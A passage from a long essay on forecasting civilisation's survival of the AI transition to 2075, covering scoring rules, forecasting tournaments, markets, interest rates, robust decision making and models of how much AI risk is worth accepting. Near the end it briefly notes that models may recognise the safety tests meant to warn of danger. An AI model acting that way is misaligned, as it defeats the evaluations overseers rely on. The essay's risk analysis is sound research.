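| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

The forecast for 2047 covers 50 years, almost exactly the time left until the end of 2075, and nobody can score it for another 21 years. Until a rare catastrophe happens, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability always score best. The specialists have scored better than the generalists so far because they gave lower probabilities to a war that didn't happen. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73).

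Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend using the *logarithmic score* for such questions instead, which is $-\ln f$ if an event given probability $f$ occurs. If a disaster happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecast of 1%. The logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6, which gives forecasters much more reason to distinguish between the two probabilities.

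### Why old predictions are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from the many other long-range forecasts made in the 20th century, but concluded that they reveal little about how accurate such forecasts are. Many are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer might fit that description, or perhaps no machine built before the 2020s does.

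Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers later found two sources for the actual number that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. And without a simple method to compare against, nobody can tell whether a correct forecast took skill. For example, it would have taken no skill to predict in 2009 that the world would have more than five billion people in 2019.

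Muehlhauser found no study of a large and varied set of forecasts over ten years or more that avoided these problems. The famous failures and successes that people cite are weak evidence either way, because both sides choose their examples after the fact. A forecast for 2075 can at least be scored later if it includes a probability, a definition of survival and a date.

### How the 2022 tournament has done so far

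By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 forecasts. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three standard tests. Across all four results, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

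The Olympiad result alone should multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of how fast AI improves by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. The other three results also favour the experts, but add less than they seem to because all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models.

But the experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They may have expected faster progress in every technology, which happened to be right for AI but not for climate technology.

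Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

These rules do well because most things change slowly and most unlikely events don't happen. That doesn't help with forecasting extinction, because a rule of no change gives extinction a probability of zero and would be right every year until it happened. Extending a trend is more useful for forecasting the date of AGI, where the trend has recently been more accurate than most people's cautious forecasts.

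The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term existential danger. If the most accurate forecasters had been less worried, that would have been a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk. As it is, neither sceptics nor people worried about existential risk can claim that the better forecasters tend to share their view.

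The results so far support changing forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but not directly forecasts of how dangerous it will be. A forecaster who relied on the superforecasters' 2022 view that AGI was probably far off should now expect the transition sooner. How likely humanity is to survive it depends on questions that none of the 38 tested. More answers will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

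### Bets that nobody can collect

Markets could in principle do better than surveys, because people who bet lose money when they are wrong. But a ticket that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because nobody would be left to spend the money. Its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected extinction.

The opposite ticket, which pays $100 in 2056 if humanity survives, doesn't work either. An ordinary safe bond that promises $100 in 2056 also pays only if somebody is there to receive it, so a buyer would value the two equally whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

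A pessimist and an optimist can still bet if the pessimist gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. The lender also has to trust the borrower to have the money at the end, and a borrower who expects the world to end has less reason to save it.

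Another approach is *reciprocal scoring*, which the tournament used. Organisers split forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. The organisers can pay these rewards once everyone has answered, without waiting for 2100. If the other group is careful and has the same evidence, the best guess at its answer should be the answer the evidence supports.

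The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards any number everyone expects, even a wrong one. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 1% earns most by saying 1%. Someone with an insight nobody else has loses money by using it. Reciprocal scoring can therefore make people think harder about the evidence they share, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. A famous estimate, such as Ord's one in ten, would also be an obvious number for two groups to settle on.

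People can also bet on what later experts will think. Isaac King set up one such market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, on Manifold Markets, where people trade with play money. In 2100 he, or whoever has taken over, will ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences that count as experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to smarter-than-human AI making humanity extinct, or causing it to suffer "a fate worse than extinction", before 2075. The rules count biological humans' voluntary digital successors as humanity, so a willing succession would not count as a disaster.

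In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, more than ten times the tournament AI experts' converted figure of 2.1% for extinction by 2075. The market's figure deserves little weight because only 17 people had traded and correcting a wrong price earns traders little. If the experts of 2100 settled on 5%, someone who had bet against the 38% would have earned about 0.6% a year over 75 years.

A trader on the site objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, since people who survive a danger tend to think it was never great. Another replied that people have managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without that bias.

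Even unbiased experts would not solve the problem, because the poll takes place only if humanity survives. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the experts of 2100 will know which. A forecaster today should say 50%. Of 1,000 worlds of each kind, 900 of the safer worlds would survive to hold the poll, but only 100 of the more dangerous ones would. The average answer across those polls would be 18%, and a sensible trader would pay no more than that. A market like this should therefore understate the risk even when it works well.

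### What interest rates might reveal

If people expect extinction, money in the future is worth less to them than money now, which should affect the *real interest rate*, the return lenders get after inflation. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that real rates could therefore reveal what investors expect from AI. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

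Someone who expects to be very rich in 20 years has little reason to save today, and someone who expects to be dead has none. In both cases people save less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer lenders a higher rate. In the simplest model,

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the real rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience (including any yearly risk of extinction), $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\sigma$ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point.

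Share prices are much harder to interpret than interest rates, because the hope of fast growth may raise them while the fear of extinction lowers them. Chow and colleagues found that, as expected, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. This is decent evidence about ordinary growth of a few per cent, but investors have never expected growth of 30% in any country, and the data contain no case of them expecting extinction.

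Long-term real interest rates were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

The 31% applies only if investors are sure that the boom is coming. If they merely think it possible, the effect is far smaller. Suppose a lender believes there is a probability $p$ that the repayment on a 30-year bond will be worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is so rich that it no longer matters. The extra yearly interest $x$ that makes up for this satisfies

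$$(1-p)(1+x)^{30} = 1$$

| Chance that doom or vast wealth makes the repayment worthless | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 8.0 points |

A rate of 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider either outcome nearly certain within 30 years, but they could still see a substantial chance of one. The rate doesn't help in choosing between the forecasts in the surveys. If investors accepted the worried experts' estimate of a 14% risk by 2075, spread evenly over the years, the real rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher than if they accepted the sceptics' 0.08%, and ordinary economic news can move rates by more than that.

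### Real rates in late 2026

Long-term real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% in May 2023, when *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited low rates as evidence that AGI was far away. It was 2.75% on 31 March 2026 and 3.19% on 23 November, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. An August auction had already produced a yield of 2.973%, the highest for a bond of that length since October 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

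There are more ordinary explanations for the rise in rates since May 2023 than fear of doom or hope of vast wealth. If those explained the whole rise, investors would have gone from ignoring these outcomes to giving them nearly a 40% chance within 30 years. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) confirms that most of this year's rise in ten-year rates is in real rates, not expected inflation, but that doesn't identify the cause. Tipswatch attributes it mostly to an inflation shock, and in November traders were almost certain that the US central bank would raise its own rate in December. Ten-year real rates were also higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, than they are now.

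Halperin doesn't read the rise as a sign of transformative AI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he said the 30-year rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He thinks rates can be evidence against 30% growth arriving soon, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect from them.

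Two studies looked for AI's influence more directly. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

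*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around the releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect AGI sooner. Investors therefore seem to react to AI progress, but the simple model predicts that yields should rise, not fall.

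In that model, a fall could mean that each release lowered the yearly probability of doom or boundless wealth by about 0.1 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because if the falls had lasted, 30 releases would have lowered the probability by about three points, and investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year.

Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders but leave buyers of safe bonds worse off, leading those buyers to save more. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

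The growth half of the argument faces objections even without such inequality. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that if growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, money could stay valuable however rich everyone becomes, and people would keep saving. They think the fear of extinction would raise rates even then.

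That half has its own difficulty, because people might not act on the fear. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases. A professional investor who thinks the market is ignoring the danger can bet on higher interest rates, but makes a usable profit only if other investors come to agree before the disaster.

Interest rates are an even worse guide to the survival of civilisation than to extinction. If a war or collapse left most people alive but poor, any savings that survived would be very valuable to them. Andrews and Farboodi note that fear of such disasters can lower interest rates on safe assets, because people want something that will still pay out in bad times. Fear of extinction and fear of collapse could therefore push rates in opposite directions, so a forecaster who saw no change in rates could not rule out either fear.

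## Reasoning and deciding under deep uncertainty

No survey, model or market has produced a probability of survival that people on all sides trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past cases, calculating it from a reliable theory, or appealing to personal judgement and a record of good forecasts.

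The first two methods work for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from data on thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and physics relates the energy of an impact to the damage it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class and no comparable theory. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only current technology.

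That leaves personal judgement, but a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate tiny risks and still have an excellent record.

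Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricted the release of AI models would have to explain how it arrived at its estimate of the risk. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

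### The number implied by a decision

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people can't avoid rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. With *p* as the risk of extinction, the rule is worth its cost if

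$$p \times 0.1 \times \$8{,}000 \text{ trillion} > \$100 \text{ billion}$$

which is true if *p* is above 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were lower than that, unless it doubts that the rule would work or values lives less.

This doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable, but the government only needs to know whether the risk is above the threshold. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study is almost ten times the threshold. A pause in AI development that cost $20 trillion and halved the risk would have a threshold of 0.5%, between the sceptics' estimate and the worried experts' 20%. The objection to using probabilities is therefore weak for cheap precautions but much stronger for expensive ones, where the decision depends on estimates nobody can verify.

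If even a tiny chance of a large enough disaster could justify a precaution, someone could demand almost anything by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for someone who puts the probability at 5% but not at one in a billion.

A single probability can also mislead because it already includes what people will do about the danger. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact might be low only because people were going to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection because the risk was low. A government therefore needs conditional forecasts of the risk with and without a given policy. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that the risk from AI without safety work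 is hard even to define, since companies make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

The worried experts' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% have an ordinary mean of about 10%. Another method is to convert both probabilities to odds, multiply the odds and take the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.0012}{0.9988}} = 0.0173$$

This is the *geometric mean of the odds*, and it corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

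The ordinary mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the two groups is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds makes sense if everyone has the same evidence and differs only through random errors that multiply the odds. For example, if the correct odds are 1 to 100, one forecaster might be ten times too high, at 1 to 10, and another ten times too low, at 1 to 1,000. The geometric mean of their odds is the correct 1 to 100, or about 1%. The ordinary mean of their probabilities is 4.6%, almost all of which comes from the higher forecast.

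The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both groups observe something four times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not. The worried experts then move from 20% to 50%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.48%. The geometric mean rises to 6.5%, whether we combine the forecasts before or after the update. But the ordinary mean of the new forecasts is 25%, while updating the old 10% mean gives 31%. Someone who began with equal trust in both groups should choose 31%, because the worried experts gave the evidence a higher probability and so now deserve more than half the weight.

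The two groups disagree about how the world works, which is not much like random error, so the ordinary mean is the better method, though the weights don't have to be equal. The geometric mean gives the same result as a weighted average in which the worried experts have an 8% chance of being right. A forecaster who prefers 1.7% to 10% should be able to defend that 8%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

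The correction that Ord and colleagues make for possibly unsound arguments also applies to forecasts of survival. Suppose an argument gives civilisation a 99.9% chance of survival and is 90% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, the chance of survival is 80%. The overall chance is

$$0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.979$$

or about 98%. The risk is 21 times as high as the argument alone suggests, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the argument until it gives 99.9999% would barely change the result. If independent checks raised the chance that it was sound from 90% to 99%, the overall chance of survival would rise to 99.7%.

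Ord and colleagues applied this idea to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Even if the physics was correct and the collider was safe, the chance of an error in the safety argument is far higher than that.

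The same correction applies to arguments for doom. If an argument implies a 1% chance of survival, and the chance would be 80% if the argument were unsound, then a 90% probability that it is sound gives an overall chance of survival of about 9%. A 50% probability that it is sound gives about 40%. Someone who finds the case for near-certain extinction persuasive, but knows that many informed people reject it, should therefore hesitate to put survival at 1%.

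Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, so correcting for that probability always depends on a guess. However, leaving out the correction is a worse guess, because it assumes the argument is certainly sound.

### Ranges of probability

A forecaster who can't defend a single number may prefer an *imprecise probability*, which is a set of probabilities, often a range. Suppose she puts the risk that civilisation won't survive to 2075 between 0.1% and 20%. She would pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if civilisation survives, and sell one for $99.90 or more. Between those prices, she could reasonably refuse to trade.

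One common decision rule is to reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. If her range is for extinction, she should support the $100 billion safety rule, because even the low end, 0.1%, is well above its threshold of 1 in 8,000. But the $20 trillion pause has a threshold of 0.5%, which is inside her range, so the decision rule allows her either to support or to oppose it. The decision rule reflects her uncertainty, but it doesn't help her decide on the pause. She also has to choose the ends of the range, and may be no more able to defend 0.1% than another forecaster is to defend a single estimate.

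People who have no idea whether civilisation will survive sometimes answer 50%, which is not neutral because it depends on how they divide up the future. Treating "civilisation survives" and "civilisation fails" as equally likely gives survival a 50% chance. Treating survival with humans in control, survival under AI rule, and failure as equally likely gives it 67%. Assigning a 50% chance each to independent disasters from AI, war and disease leaves a 12.5% chance of avoiding all three.

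The choice of date causes the same problem. Giving 50% to survival until 2050 and 50% to survival until 2075 implies that there is no risk in the 25 years between. In one model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They average 50% only because of the levels he listed. Equal weights on 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 99% would give an average of 27%.

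### Cluelessness about distant effects

Even with a reliable forecast, it may be impossible to tell whether an action will do good in the long run. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who helps a stranger cross the road. This slightly delays the traffic, which could change when some couples conceive and therefore which people are born. Either helping or not helping could lead to the birth of a dictator, and nothing suggests that one is more likely to do so than the other. She argues that we can reasonably ignore effects like these.

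Slowing AI development is harder to assess because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. It would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less cautious countries or, if the rules exempted national security, into military projects. Hardware could keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early could also seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Not knowing which effects are larger doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out.

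Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, and it is one of the main reasons for using imprecise probabilities. It is less severe for survival to 2075 than for the next million years, because people alive now can correct a policy only if it goes wrong in their lifetimes. For example, they can observe within a few years whether a pause has driven research underground, and change the policy if it has.

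### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) develops a method called *robust decision making* for decisions under *deep uncertainty*, where people can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then find the best plan for it. The aim is to find a plan that does reasonably well in many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

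The method has four steps, which the analysts repeat until they have a plan that decision-makers accept:

1. The people involved list their goals, the actions available to them, the uncertainties outside their control and the possible links between these.
2. A computer works out how each plan performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. The analysts identify which conditions make a plan fail.
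4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, and compare the gain with the cost.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. The agency's 25-year plan had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and it went well over budget in about 120 of them. Most of those failures combined lower rainfall, a smaller share of rain reaching the underground reservoirs, and a larger than expected loss of imported water to climate change. If the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind, and acted if it was, the number of failures fell to about 30.

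The method can also show that a forecast depends on a single assumption. In 2007 two US government bodies predicted that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. When Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs, they found that almost any other level of compensation reversed the result.

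For AI, the plans might be to race, to slow down or to pause, and the main uncertainty is how likely civilisation is to survive the transition if companies race. The next table scores these plans in an invented example. Each score is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of surviving, on a scale from 0 to 100. Slowing removes 40% of the risk but delays the benefits of AI, which reduces the value of surviving by 3%. Pausing removes 70% of the risk and reduces that value by 10%.

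| Chance of survival if companies race | Racing | Slowing | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 67.9 | 76.5 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 91.2 | 87.3 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 96.4 | 89.7 |

Each plan is best in one row. To compare them across rows, analysts often use *regret*, the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future. If the chance of survival is 50%, racing has a regret of 26.5 points, because it scores 50 and pausing would have scored 76.5. Delay may also fail to reduce the risk, because research continues elsewhere, or may increase it. The next table gives each plan's largest regret across the three survival odds. In the last row, slowing raises the risk by a quarter and pausing by half.

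| Effect of delay | Racing | Slowing | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk | 26.5 | 8.6 | 9.9 or less |
| Leaves the risk unchanged | 0 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Raises the risk | 0 | 13.6 | 27.5 |

Slowing is never more than 13.6 points worse than the best plan, while racing and pausing can each be more than 26 points worse. Slowing is therefore the most robust of the three on these numbers, but the result depends on which futures are included. Someone who added a future with a 1% chance of survival, and left out the futures in which delay raises the risk, would find pausing the most robust. Leaving out a future gives it no weight, so the method reduces the need for probabilities but does not remove it. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one.

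Analysts can also work out which beliefs would justify each plan. If delay lowers the risk as in the first table, the best plan is to race when the risk from racing is below about 7%, slow down when it is between 7% and 22%, and pause when it is higher. Two people who disagree about a pause can then debate whether the risk from racing is above 22% and whether a pause would work, instead of debating their exact forecasts.

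Governments could also make a plan that changes as they learn more, as the water agency did. They might allow development to continue while building the inspections and legal powers needed for a pause, and agree in advance which findings would trigger one. If these preparations lowered the plan's score by one point and revealed the true odds in time, the plan would always come within a point of the best score in the first table. Learning the odds in time would be hard, because AI can change much faster than a water supply and models may recognise the tests meant to provide the warning.

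*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States. The aim is to prevent strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win or slow the AGI race.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

The scores in the example put a simple price on delay. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examined what the benefits of AI would have to be worth to justify a risk of extinction. In his first model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people pay to avoid danger, and consumption per person is about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. It is best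 to keep using AI as long as

$$\text{value of a year of life (in years of consumption)} < \frac{\text{extra growth}}{\text{yearly risk}} = \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10$$

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so at some point they should stop. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (*logarithmic utility*), a year of life reaches the threshold of ten years of consumption when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra money loses its value faster, with a *risk aversion* of 2 instead of 1, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold falls to five years of consumption, and it is best not to start even with logarithmic utility.

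In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra money loses its value | Richer only | Richer and living twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion about 1) | 35% | 57% |
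| Faster (risk aversion 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If the chance of survival is 99%, adopting AI is worthwhile in every case. At 90%, it is worthwhile only if AI lengthens lives or extra money stays valuable as people get richer, and at 50% only if both are true. If the value of extra money falls quickly, wealth alone can't justify a large risk. With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives make more difference because the gain, like the possible loss, is in years of life.

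Bostrom goes further by assuming that superintelligence could cure ageing. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then adds to the average person's expected life as long as

$$(1 - \text{risk}) \times 1400 > 40$$

so any risk below 97% would be acceptable. The benefit depends heavily on the cure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

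The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting is often better, because safety research can reduce the risk. If the risk is now 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that the best delay is 9.4 years. His model gives the launch date that maximises the life expectancy of people alive today, so it ignores everyone who might be born later.

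A planner who cared only about civilisation's survival would wait much longer. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder in which it is best to launch once the safety gained by waiting no longer exceeds the background risk of waiting. The next table applies this rule, assuming the same 10% yearly progress in safety and a background risk of 0.1% a year that a successful launch would eliminate.

| Chance of surviving a launch today | Best delay for the lifespans of people alive today | Best delay for civilisation's survival |
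|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 90% | None | 22 years |
| 99% | None | 7 months |

In the middle row, two people who agree on every probability choose launch dates 22 years apart. In each year of delay, many people alive today die of age and disease. Civilisation can survive those deaths, so the planner accepts them to make the launch safer.

The best delay also differs among people alive today. Someone of 85 has more reason to hurry than someone of 20, and a person in poor health or poverty has less to lose. Bostrom grants that few people would toss a coin for the chance to double their remaining life if losing meant immediate death. The best delays often become longer when he allows for this caution and for people caring less about the distant future.

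In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Testing makes a fixed launch date unnecessary, because developers can launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one modelled case with AGI five years away, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowered the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing lowers the risk only if developers respond to failed tests.

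Counting future generations changes the answer again. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of the future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Jones likewise finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. That result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and adopting their view would lower the acceptable risk.

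### What survival to 2075 would mean for later centuries

Survival to a fixed date is useful as a forecast but would be a poor goal, since a government could improve the chances by postponing a dangerous launch until 2076. Forecasters who agree about survival to that date can also disagree greatly about the risk afterwards. The two imaginary forecasters both gave survival 87%, but one expected an early and fairly safe transition and the other a late and dangerous one. If civilisation reaches 2076, the first should see only a 16% chance that the transition is still to come, and a remaining risk from it of less than 2%. The second should see a 91% chance that it is still to come, and a remaining risk of about 45% if it eventually happens.

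Some writers hope that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a short period of high risk that will be followed by a long period of safety. Jones cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people are now advanced enough to face serious dangers but not yet rich enough to pay for preventing them. Others expect safety to come from greater wisdom, settlements in space or an aligned superintelligence.

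The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), showed how much depends on this hope. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the same value. The expected future is then worth four centuries:

$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = 4$$

Eliminating all the risk in this century, but not in later ones, would raise the expected value of the future from four centuries to five. The gain is one century, whatever the level of risk, because humanity would still face the same dangers afterwards. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the expected value would be 800 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add another 200.

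Thorstad therefore argues that people who think the risk is high now can't claim that reducing it has enormous value unless they also expect it to become very low soon and stay low for a very long time. He doubts that the usual reasons for expecting this are good enough. Space settlements, for example, would protect people from an asteroid but perhaps not from a hostile superintelligence, and greater wealth can pay for new weapons as well as for safety. An aligned superintelligence might keep the risk low, but that assumes that alignment succeeds and the resulting order lasts. His argument matters less for people alive today, who have good reason to avoid extinction now even if it would come in the next century anyway.

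*Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes between *surviving* and *flourishing*. Surviving means avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value. Flourishing is how good the future is if we survive, compared with the best we could feasibly achieve. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but the surviving future would achieve only 10% of its potential value. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as feasible would raise it to 80%.

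They suspect that a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital beings that can suffer, could make even a peaceful and prosperous world miss most of its potential value. People will disagree if they think a world of long, free and happy lives would be close to the best possible. If such a world achieved 80% of its potential and had an 80% chance of surviving, guaranteeing survival and perfecting the future would each raise its expected value by 16 percentage points, from 64% to 80% of the best possible.
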